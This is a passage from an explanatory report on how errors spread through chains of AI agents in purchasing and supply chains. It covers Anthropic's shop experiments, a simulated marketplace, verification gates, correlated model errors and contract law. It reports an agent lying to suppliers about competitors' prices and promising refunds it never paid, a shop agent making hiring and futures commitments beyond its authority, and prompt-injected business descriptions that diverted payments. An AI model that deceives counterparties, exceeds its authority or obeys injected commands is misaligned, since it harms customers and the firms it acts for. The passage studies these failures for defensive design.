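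Errors in front of a customer come to light sooner. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* recounts that McDonald's ended an AI drive-through trial in 2024 after videos showed the system adding several drinks when a customer had asked for one, and putting butter in ice cream orders. A driver can hand back unwanted items, but a wrong stock count may go unnoticed until a shelf is empty or a delivery doesn't fit in the storeroom.

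### Anthropic's shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first phase was partly simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

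For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including one that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. The agent also had to look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

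Anthropic considers the compulsory procedure one of the most effective changes, but it made many changes at once, so their separate effects are hard to measure. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so some of the improvement may reflect less demanding customers.

Adding a manager was less successful. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a "CEO" agent that set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the CEO approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than a discount would have. Anthropic suggests the shop may have become profitable despite the CEO. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

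In the most instructive mistake, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The CEO agent drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price in January was higher, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it was lower, the employee would pay the shop. Neither agent objected. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans such contracts, and the CEO agent cancelled the plan.

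If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed only $60. But checking the arithmetic would have revealed no error, and a second agent had already approved the deal. Anthropic had given the shop's agent no payment tool so that it would have to ask a person before buying anything. That safeguard may not cover a promise to pay later, because the agent can make one just by writing a message.

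The shopkeeper made other promises it had no authority to make. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another time, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the CEO agent. The shopkeeper accepted this, but confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive. It announced that a member of staff had won the job, and Anthropic's staff had to take back control.

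Employees often tried to trick the agent, so these incidents don't show how often it would fail with ordinary customers. They are better evidence of what a second agent adds when it is a copy of the first.

### Stories that are harder to check

CNBC's 2026 report "Silent failure at scale" includes two stories about larger businesses. In one, a drinks maker's system misread new holiday labels and kept producing cans. In the other, a refund agent drifted from its company's policy. The number of cans varies between retellings, so it is a poor guide to how much such a failure costs.

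The drinks story still illustrates how an error might reinforce itself. If a system doesn't recognise the newly labelled cans as stock, producing more of them doesn't reduce the apparent shortage, so the system will keep ordering production until somebody checks the warehouse.

An engineer who built a supply-chain system from several agents reports that, during early testing, one agent made a 5 per cent error when it extracted data from a contract. The data passed through three more agents, and the final price was wrong by 30 per cent. The system kept running and produced a financial record that looked correct.

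The story includes no one else who could confirm it, and "a 5 per cent error" could mean either a number that was 5 per cent off or a mistake in one field out of 20. Even so, the growth is easy to believe. If four agents each added 5 per cent, the total error would be only about 22 per cent, but a single subtraction can increase the percentage error more than that. Suppose a contract sets a charge of $120 and a later agent deducts a credit of $100, leaving $20. If the first agent reads the charge as $126, the result is $26, which is 30 per cent too high. The error in the brake-lever order grew in the same way when the second agent subtracted the stock.

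None of these accounts describes an error travelling through a chain of agents at several companies. The Stockholm café comes closest, because its wrong orders reached real suppliers, but people at those suppliers could read the emails and cancel the orders.

### What changes at a company boundary?

The parts maker's purchasing agent could in principle open the salesperson's email and see "1,200.0", but the forge's agent receives only a part number, a quantity, a price and a date. It can't tell from these where the quantity came from or how likely the model was to write a different one. The parts maker could attach the email, but it may not want a supplier to know who its customers are or what they pay.

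The forge does have one piece of evidence of its own, the parts maker's order history, and an order 13 times the usual size stands out against it. But a large order is good news for the forge, and querying it risks annoying a customer whose business really has grown.

The sender may also be lying. Brooks reports that in an earlier Andon Labs test with a vending machine business, an agent gave suppliers false information about competitors' prices to get a better deal and promised customers refunds that it never paid. A company can build its own agents to report honestly to one another, but it has no such control over other parties' agents.

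A message that crosses the boundary can also create a commitment. The forge's agent may accept the purchase order within seconds, and after that the parts maker may need the forge's consent to change it.

Finally, each company sees only part of the cost. Suppose the forge spends $2 on aluminium and $1.50 on work for each blank, and sells it for $4. Of the 11,700 blanks in the order, 10,800 are surplus. The forge can resell unused aluminium at a loss of 20 cents per blank, but a finished blank that nobody wants is worth only $1 as scrap. (All these figures are invented.) The loss then depends on when somebody notices:

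| When the error comes to light | Total loss to the two firms | If the order binds, the parts maker loses | If it doesn't, the forge loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forge buys metal | $0 | $5,400 | $0 |
| After it buys metal | $2,160 | $7,560 | $2,160 |
| After it has made the blanks | $27,000 | $32,400 | $27,000 |

In every row, the parts maker's loss is $5,400 higher than the two firms' combined loss because a binding order entitles the forge to its expected profit of 50 cents on each surplus blank. The law determines how the firms divide the loss, but it can't reduce the total once the metal is cut.

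Neither firm could draw up this table alone. The parts maker doesn't know what the forge pays for aluminium or when it will start work, and the forge doesn't know that 10,800 of the blanks are useless. An agent that minimises its own company's costs could therefore treat a one-day delay as harmless when it costs the two firms together $2,160, or even $24,840.

### Agents on both sides of a sale

In December 2025, Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long market similar to classified ads, in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in real sales between its employees. Each of the 69 participants had $100, and Claude agents handled every negotiation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out.

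Liang and Xu found similarly uneven deals in their simulated negotiations. Project Deal used real goods with real owners, who might have been expected to notice the unevenness but didn't. A purchasing manager who sees only a completed contract has no more information than they did. But the stakes in Project Deal were low and everyone worked for the same company, so we can't tell from the result how large the losses would be between firms.

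*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes a larger but simulated market. Assistant agents bought on behalf of invented customers, and service agents sold on behalf of invented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant could search, ask businesses questions, receive offers and pay.

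The researchers measured what customer i gained from transaction j as

U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, and is set at twice the average price of the items. P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If meals average $10, a suitable $9 meal leaves the customer $20 − $9 = $11 better off, while a $9 meal at a restaurant without the requested live music leaves them $9 worse off. Counting a partial match as worthless is harsh for a dinner, but it suits industrial parts, where a blank in the wrong alloy may be useless.

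GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the assistants received the three best-matching businesses. They did worse with an ordinary search tool, but the leading commercial models still beat a program that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities. Asking questions evidently helped, because an agent could find out about parking or live music before paying.

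Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut total customer gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its results didn't improve. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations filled the models' context with poor options and brought in unsuitable offers early.

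Early offers were a problem because the agents tended to accept them. In a separate test, they chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. The paper puts the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but this overstates the mildest case, in which GPT-4.1, buying from contractors, chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. The test did not measure how much money the agents lost by taking the offers they chose.

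This preference is worrying in a supply chain because it rewards suppliers for checking less before they quote. Suppose the parts maker's agent asks three forges for a quote. One replies immediately, while the other two first check whether they have the metal and the machine time. If the agent takes the first reply, it favours the forge that did the least checking, and over time the other two have a reason to stop checking.

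Bansal and colleagues also tested what happens when a business puts false claims or disguised commands in its description. In one case, the business used a fake emergency system message to claim that rival restaurants were under investigation. Such commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tricks, but it could still buy carelessly, accepting the first offer every time in some conditions.

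The experiment used 2025 models in a market without reputations, repeat business or refunds, all of which help real buyers avoid bad suppliers. No business bought from another, so the experiment measured errors in a single sale and not how they spread up a supply chain. Bansal and colleagues say their software could support a supply chain if agents both bought and sold.

### Who pays for the surplus blanks?

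Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist whom Brooks interviewed about the Stockholm café, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The parts maker faces the simpler question of whether it has to pay for 11,700 blanks when it needed 900.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision, suggests that a company would have little success arguing that its software placed an order and that nobody at the company meant to. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could fly first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required approval before travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, the customer brought a claim and won. The British Columbia tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

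The airline lost even though, as SAN notes, its chatbot had linked to the correct policy. A forge with a long record of small orders might get less sympathy than a grieving traveller who didn't read a second web page. The case also has limited authority, because it was a small consumer claim about wrong information and other courts don't have to follow it. But under ordinary principles, a company is usually responsible for the content of messages it lets a system send in its name.

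The parts maker's better argument is that the order was a mistake. Courts don't normally release a buyer from a contract just because it made an error, but they may if the seller knew about the error. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this rule to two parties that traded by computer. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. After a fault in Quoine's systems, B2C2's program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had been mistaken about the price.

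The program could only follow its instructions, so most of the judges asked what its programmer had known or foreseen when he wrote it. They found that he had not intended to profit from a mistake of this kind. The trades therefore remained valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

This test is difficult to apply to the forge's agent. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to accept 11,700 blanks, and its developers couldn't have predicted its exact response. A court might look instead at what the person who deployed the agent expected, or at whether any employee saw the order before the forge cut the metal. If a clerk noticed the quantity, guessed that it was wrong and said nothing, the parts maker would have a fair chance of getting out of the order. If no human saw it, there may be nobody whose knowledge counts. Automating more of the forge's order desk could therefore make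 it harder for customers to escape their mistakes.

The quantity is also less suspicious than the price in *Quoine*. No sensible buyer would pay 250 times the market rate, but a bicycle maker might well need 12,000 brake levers for a big contract.

The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed such cases in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that adopt it. The model law generally attributes an automated system's actions to the party that uses the system. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

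The parts maker would have to meet both conditions. It could probably meet the second, since the forge's own records show that the order is 13 times the normal size. The first may be harder, because language models are well known to misread numbers. The forge could reply that anyone who lets a model place orders should expect an occasional wrong quantity. The parts maker might answer that it expected small slips, not a tenfold error, and a court would have to decide how specific the expectation has to be.

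European AI law is unlikely to determine who pays for these losses. Article 25 of the EU AI Act, which covers responsibilities along the AI supply chain, requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Once they apply, these duties will cover uses such as recruitment, which could matter for an agent that hires baristas in Stockholm. An agent that orders brake-lever blanks would not normally count as high-risk, and even if it did, Article 25 doesn't determine who pays for surplus blanks.

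The parts maker could try to recover its loss from the company that sold it the agent, but software contracts often cap what the seller has to pay. In the example, no employee at the forge knew of the error, so the parts maker would probably bear most of the loss.

The two firms could instead agree in their supply contract that an order more than three times the monthly average binds neither side until a named person at each company has confirmed it. The person at the parts maker could then catch the error by checking the quantity against the salesperson's email before the forge bought any metal, and the parts maker would owe the forge nothing for the surplus.

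## Where can an error still be caught?

Someone at the parts maker can catch the misread order by comparing it with the salesperson's email, which still shows "1,200.0". The comparison gets harder with every handoff, because the figure of 11,700 blanks on the purchase order isn't in the email.

### From a wrong number to an approved conclusion

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how quickly errors become harder to spot in a workflow that writes financial reports. A researcher agent copies figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculates changes and ratios, a writer agent turns the results into prose, and a reviewer agent checks that the report is consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings. A program planted 346 errors in the researcher's output across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent and shifting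 percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In the paper's illustration, an error changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst then calculates a rise of 8.3 per cent from the previous year, the writer attributes it to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned. If the previous year's figure was right, costs actually fell by about 4 per cent. Correcting the cost figure would no longer be enough, because the growth rate and the explanation would still be wrong.

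The researchers looked for the planted errors after each stage in two ways. GPT-4o read the text and flagged suspicious claims without seeing the filings. A conventional program compared the numbers with a list of correct values.

| Output of | GPT-4o finds | Program finds | At least one finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
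| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came at the first two handoffs, where figures became calculations and then prose. The review stage made little difference because the reviewer changed little. At the end, 23.7 per cent of the errors went undetected by both methods.

Part of this decline may be harmless, because some errors disappear along the way and are no longer there to catch. In a separate run without any checks, only 60.7 per cent of the planted errors were still in the final report, since later agents had left out or corrected the rest.

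A stronger model catches more errors, but it can't replace the filings. When Singh and Pawar asked other models to inspect the researcher's output, detection ranged from 51 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 87 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. Wrong dollar amounts were harder to find than wrong percentages, and even the Qwen model found only 86 per cent of them, against 98 per cent for percentages. A model without the source can judge only whether a number is plausible, and costs overstated by 15 per cent can look plausible for a large company, as can an order for 12,000 brake levers.

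### Gates at every handoff

A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop an output or return it for correction. Singh and Pawar put a gate after each of the first three agents in their last experiment. Each gate compared the numbers with the correct values, marked the wrong ones and gave the next agent the correct values to use instead. The planted errors survived in 16.2 per cent of cases, compared with 58.4 per cent when the same check ran only at the end. The share of reports with no planted errors rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

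The comparison exaggerates the importance of timing, because the check at the end could flag errors but not correct them. The error survival rate was therefore bound to be close to the 60.7 per cent of a workflow with no checks. A final check that sent the report back to the writer might have done much better. The parts maker's last check could also be useful, because it can block the purchase order before the forge receives it. But to recognise the error, it would need the email and the stock figure as well as the 11,700.

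The gates also had a list of correct values for the figures they checked, which few companies could provide. If the parts maker had a reliable list of what its customers wanted, it wouldn't need an agent to read their orders. The 16.2 per cent is therefore closer to a best case than to what a company should expect from its own gates.

Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm. In 87 of them, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one, which left gaps in the reports. This helps explain why quality ratings were lower with gates (3.93 out of 5) than with the final check (4.44). The rater judged only whether a report was consistent, so a smooth report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. In a purchase order, a gap is usually better than a wrong figure, because an order with no quantity can't go out.

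### Three gates, but mostly the same misses

By Singh and Pawar's figures, the first gate missed 24.6 per cent of the errors, the second 48.3 per cent and the third 89.3 per cent. If these misses were unrelated, the share that got past all three would be

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

This can't be compared with the 23.7 per cent that nobody found in the first experiment. That experiment had no gates, used a different model for the agents, and measured whether two kinds of inspection could find an error in the finished text. The right comparison comes from the run with gates, in which at least one gate caught 76.9 per cent of the errors. The other 23.1 per cent got past all three, more than twice the share that independent gates would have missed. (Fewer survived to the final report, presumably because later agents left some of those numbers out.)

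The first gate caught about 261 of the 346 errors. The other two together caught only about five of the 85 it missed. If the second gate had caught 51.7 per cent of those 85, as in the paper's model, it would have found 44. Its detection rate came almost entirely from errors the first gate had already flagged. All three gates ran the same program with the same list, so if the program couldn't match a number at one gate, perhaps because of its units, the next gate was likely to miss it too.

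Singh and Pawar recommend spending money on the first gate before the others, and the counts seem to support them. But the second gate may also have helped, mainly by repeating warnings that the analyst had ignored. Although the first gate had flagged most of the errors, 70.2 per cent of all the planted errors still appeared in the analyst's output. After the second gate, the writer's output contained 24.6 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent in the workflow without gates. The researchers didn't test the first gate alone, so a company that installs only that one shouldn't expect the same protection.

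### What each kind of check can catch

A check can work only if it compares an output with something that the error hasn't already changed. The checks that a purchasing department might use differ mainly in what they compare:

| Check | What it compares | Does it stop 12,000 in place of 1,200? |
|---|---|---|
| Format rule | The quantity with the form the database requires | No, because 12,000 is a positive whole number |
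| Range rule | The quantity with the customer's earlier orders | Yes, if the limit is below 12,000 |
| Three-way match | Purchase order, delivery record and invoice | No, because all three show 11,700 blanks |
| Order confirmation | The recorded order with the customer's own copy | Yes, if the customer reads it |
| Source check | The recorded order with the salesperson's email | Yes, unless the check misreads the email in the same way |
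| Second model without the email | The order with what the model finds plausible | Probably not |

Format rules are easy to apply and catch a common type of error. *MASLab* (2025), a software collection for testing multi-agent systems, includes an analysis of one system's failures on three sets of test questions. Roughly 22 to 57 per cent of the failures were format errors, depending on the set, and the rest were wrong answers. A format rule can catch the format errors and send the output back, but it can't detect the wrong answers.

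A range rule needs a limit. If the bicycle maker usually orders about 1,200 levers and the limit is three times that, the rule stops an order for 12,000 but lets through one for 2,100, even if an agent got that number by swapping the first two digits of 1,200. It would also delay a genuine order for 4,000. Lowering the limit would catch smaller errors but delay more genuine orders, so the rule is best suited to errors that are large relative to normal variation.

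The three-way match is a standard control in purchasing. Before paying an invoice, a company compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the forge delivers 11,000 blanks and bills for 11,700, the mismatch stops the payment. But even if somebody counted the boxes by hand, the delivery record confirms only that the forge sent what the purchase order requested. When the purchase order is wrong, all three documents still agree, and the match takes place after the forge has made the blanks.

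The parts maker can catch the misread order only by checking it against a record from before the mistake, and the bicycle maker has one in its purchasing system. If the parts maker sends a confirmation for 12,000 levers before buying any metal, the bicycle maker can compare it with its order for 1,200. Neither firm has to open its internal files to the other. But the check fails if the bicycle maker's purchasing agent files every confirmation without comparing the numbers.

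A source check goes back to the email. A conventional program could find the text "1,200.0" and convert it by a fixed rule, which would give 1,200 every time. A fixed rule can still be wrong for some inputs. A German customer who writes "1.200" means twelve hundred, but a rule written for British number formats would read it as 1.2. An engineer can at least find such a fault by testing, since the rule will behave the same way in use.

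### How many failures come from weak checks?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks. Its classification, MAST, lists 14 kinds of failure, identified by examining 150 of the records with human experts. A language model then labeled the whole collection.

The verification category accounts for about 23.5 per cent of the failures, according to the breakdown in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Missing or incomplete checks make up 8.2 percentage points of this, and checks that gave the wrong result make up 9.1. The remaining 6.2 points are runs that ended too early, which isn't always a fault in checking. Without those runs, the share due to weak checks would be about 17 per cent.

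Both figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how many runs better checks would save. A run may fail because an agent misunderstood its task, but a good check might still have caught the result. In one of the tests by Cemri and colleagues, adding a check against the overall goal of the task improved success by 15.6 per cent. The parts maker could similarly check whether the purchase order supplies what the customer wanted.

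The frameworks failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, but these rates are a poor guide to how often they would fail in business use. The tasks were coding, mathematics and general assistance benchmarks, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each team also shared a coordinator and a workspace. Agents at separate companies keep their own records and serve different interests, which can lead to failures that MAST has no category for.

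### Why a second model is a weaker check than it looks

Adding another model as a reviewer takes little effort, but its benefit depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 per cent of wrong orders. If their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) of wrong orders get past both. If they miss exactly the same orders, 20 per cent still get through, and the second checker adds cost without catching any more errors.

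For the cases in between, let q be the share that each checker misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

q² + ρ × q(1 − q)

When q is 20 per cent, this is 4 per cent plus 16 per cent times ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the share of errors that both miss from 4 to 12 per cent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provided early large-scale evidence that models share mistakes. The study examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the second leaderboard, the rate was 42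 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases in which both were wrong, although the companies have no publicly known connection. Some agreement beyond random chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but a wrong answer that both models choose will still pass the review. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers and found that they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted mistakes that they made themselves.

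These figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong. To find how often the second is wrong when the first is, we need the correlation ρ, which newer studies have measured.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a standard formula:

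effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated votes from k models. Nine models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main set, and they were right on 90.9 per cent of these. Independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions, barely more than the best single model at 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets the best model beat the majority. The questions were difficult in an unusual way, because the "right" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people who often disagreed. The quantity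 in an email is less open to opinion, so models would probably be more accurate there, but their agreement could still give false reassurance.

A company that buys its second opinion from a rival provider may find that both models make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the newest measurement, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Smaller open models were less accurate, at about 66 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models.

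Putting these correlations into the formula for two checkers gives a rough idea of what they might mean for wrong orders:

| Correlation of misses | Both checkers miss | Where a similar correlation appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Independent checkers |
| 0.07 | 5% | A leading model and a small open model (Hossain and colleagues) |
| 0.39 | 10% | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) |
| 0.56 | 13% | Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) |
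| 1 | 20% | Identical blind spots |

The table assumes that every checker misses 20 per cent of errors, which is too low for the small open model. A checker that is wrong a third of the time may add independent evidence and still make the decision worse. Hossain and colleagues found that, in the 400 cases, a group of 11 leading and small models provided more independent evidence than the three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5 against 93.3 per cent. On a second set of questions, the mixed group did better.

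We can also calculate the overlap for a task closer to checking orders, using counts from Singh and Pawar's appendix. When they asked several models to inspect the researcher's figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 planted errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If the misses had been unrelated, about 23 errors would have escaped both models, but 45 did, about twice as many. The second model was still a useful check because it cut the number of errors that got through by about half.

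Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all the reviewers miss the same 5 per cent of errors, and each independently catches 80 per cent of the rest. One reviewer lets through 24 per cent of all errors, two let through 8.8 per cent and three let through about 5.8 per cent. Further reviewers make little difference, because the figure can't fall below 5 per cent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this limit as a blind-spot ceiling.

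The same paper cites Tsui (2025), who found that 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5 per cent of their own errors, although they could correct the same errors when these were presented as coming from outside. This suggests that a fresh copy of the model makes a better reviewer than the agent that did the work, because it sees the work as another agent's output, though it may still repeat the same misreading.

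A company can measure the overlap by planting known errors in old orders and giving the orders to both checkers. Suppose it plants 200 wrong quantities and each checker misses 40. Independent checkers would share about eight of those misses. If these two share 30, the company would do better to replace one of them with a range rule or a program that reads the email, whose mistakes are likely to have different causes.

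### Which agent needs the evidence most?

Giving every agent the original documents would be expensive, because model providers charge by the amount of text each agent processes. A company with a limited budget would want to know which agent's errors are most likely to affect the result.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from measurements of each agent. They ran the same question twice, once normally and once with an error in the input. A language model then compared the two runs and scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. If an agent's output changes half as much as its input, its response is 0.5. An agent with a response near 0 ignores or corrects the error, and one with a response near 1 passes it on.

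In the simplest version, the responses multiply along a route and add up where routes meet. Suppose an error reaches the final agent by two routes. The first passes through agents with responses of 0.9 and 0.5, which leaves 0.45 of the original change, and the second passes through one agent with a response of 0.2. The final agent's input then changes by 0.65 times the original change. The full method keeps separate scores for four kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevance, because one kind can lead to another. It also estimates how each agent's input depends on the messages it receives.

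The tests covered six arrangements of agents and three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean that every situation was ranked correctly. A simpler method that predicted the final result directly from the initial error, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. The new method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25. It is therefore more useful for deciding where to put a check than for estimating how many wrong orders will get through.

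Yu and colleagues then used their estimates to choose one agent in each workflow to receive relevant passages from a set of documents. Compared with a workflow without the documents, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 per cent more tokens. Giving the same passages to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them only to the chosen agent. It was more accurate for two of the three models, though by only two points for one of them, and less accurate for the third.

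These gains come from questions without planted errors, so they show that the evidence helped the agents answer, not that it stopped a known error from spreading. The researchers also didn't compare their chosen agent with a randomly picked one in this test. Giving the documents to almost any agent would probably have produced some of the 19-point gain. The document collection came from the test questions and was more likely to contain the answer than a company's archive would be.

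In another of their experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, when a false fact was in an input that all the agents shared. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, since the other agents still had the correct version. The parts maker's order database is a shared input, so once it holds 12,000, no later agent has a different figure to compare it with. A check is therefore most valuable just before the first agent writes to the database.

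### Sending the source along with the number

A later agent can check a number only if it knows where the number came from. The term for this information is provenance. At the parts maker, the first agent could send a short record in place of a bare quantity:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 12,000 |
| Source | Salesperson's email, second line |
| Exact text in the source | 1,200.0 |
| Origin | The first agent read it from the email |
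| Checks so far | Format only |

A conventional program can now check that the exact text appears in the email. It should do this because a model can invent a quotation as easily as a number. The program can then convert the text by a fixed rule and compare the result with the quantity. Here they differ, so the order stops at the first handoff.

The second agent's record would show that 11,700 is 12,000 minus 300 and link to both inputs. If somebody later corrects the 12,000, a program can recalculate the 11,700 and list every document that used it. Xie and colleagues' message-lineage defence keeps a similar record for claims.

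It is still unclear how much such records reduce errors in practice. Singh and Pawar list fixed data fields and citations as alternatives to their gates but haven't compared them. The records don't help when the source is wrong. If the salesperson had typed 12,000, every link would lead back to that false number.

Uncertainty can get lost at a handoff, just as a source can. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting workflow in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. A note such as "90 per cent confident" might have helped a little, but it wouldn't have specified what to check. A note such as "The email says 1,200.0, which could mean 1,200 or 12,000" gives the next agent a specific question to answer and prevents it from treating a guess as a fact.

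The later agent must be free to act on the doubt. Meiklejohn summarises the MAS-FIRE experiment, in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. DeepSeek-V3 still coped in 70.6 per cent of cases, but GPT-5 did so in only 6.3 per cent, apparently because it followed the bad instruction more strictly. A company that tells its buying agent to "process all requirements from planning" may be giving it a milder version of the same instruction.

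### When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent abstains when it declines to answer and asks for help or more information. MAST lists failure to ask for clarification as a separate category, accounting for 6.8 per cent of the failures. Tests often discourage asking. Yu and colleagues, for example, scored abstentions as wrong answers, which makes sense when a question has a known answer and nobody is available to help. In purchasing, abstaining may delay an order by a few minutes but prevent a mistake that wastes a lorry-load of metal.

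A simple rule compares these costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's answer is wrong, L the loss if the company acts on a wrong answer, and c the cost of asking. If asking always reveals the right answer, the agent should ask whenever

p × L > c

Suppose asking the salesperson a question costs $20 in time and delay. In the previous section's example, a binding order for 11,700 blanks could cost the parts maker $32,400, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 1 in 1,600. For an order of 30 blanks at $4 each, the company can lose at most $120, so the agent should ask only if the chance is above about 17 per cent.

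A company is unlikely to know whether its agent errs once in 1,000 or once in 3,000 large orders, because telling the difference would require many thousands of checked orders. For the biggest orders, it is simpler to ask for confirmation every time. For small ones, a rough estimate of the error rate is enough, and the company can get it from past orders rather than from the model's reported confidence.

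A company might also tell its agents to ask only when two models disagree. This would catch many random slips but miss the errors that models share, and Kohli's unanimous panel was wrong on about one question in 11. If both models read 12,000, the order would go out. A large possible loss should therefore trigger a question even when the models agree.

The workflow also needs a way to record that an answer is missing. If the first agent leaves the quantity empty, the next may fill in last month's figure, and if it enters zero, the next may conclude that no blanks are needed. The database should have a separate status, "quantity not confirmed", that prevents the buying agent from creating a purchase order. Other orders can continue while this one waits for the salesperson's reply.

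## Why is it hard for people to supervise such a chain?

A salesperson can confirm one quantity in a minute or two, but a larger company's agents could raise hundreds of such questions a day. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's agents make 10,000 handoffs a day, and 1 per cent contain an error. An automatic detector catches 80 per cent of the errors but also flags 5 per cent of the correct handoffs.

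The detector then flags 80 of the 100 wrong handoffs and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Staff receive 575 flags, and only 14 per cent of them are real errors. At three minutes each, the flags take almost 29 hours to check, a full day's work for about four people. Even if those people make no mistakes, the 20 errors the detector missed still go through.

The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

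| Change | Flags a day | Share that are real errors | Hours of checking | Errors never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 575 | 14% | 29 | 20 |
| Agents make a tenth as many errors | 508 | 1.6% | 25 | 2 |
| Detector flags only 1% of correct handoffs | 179 | 45% | 9 | 20 |
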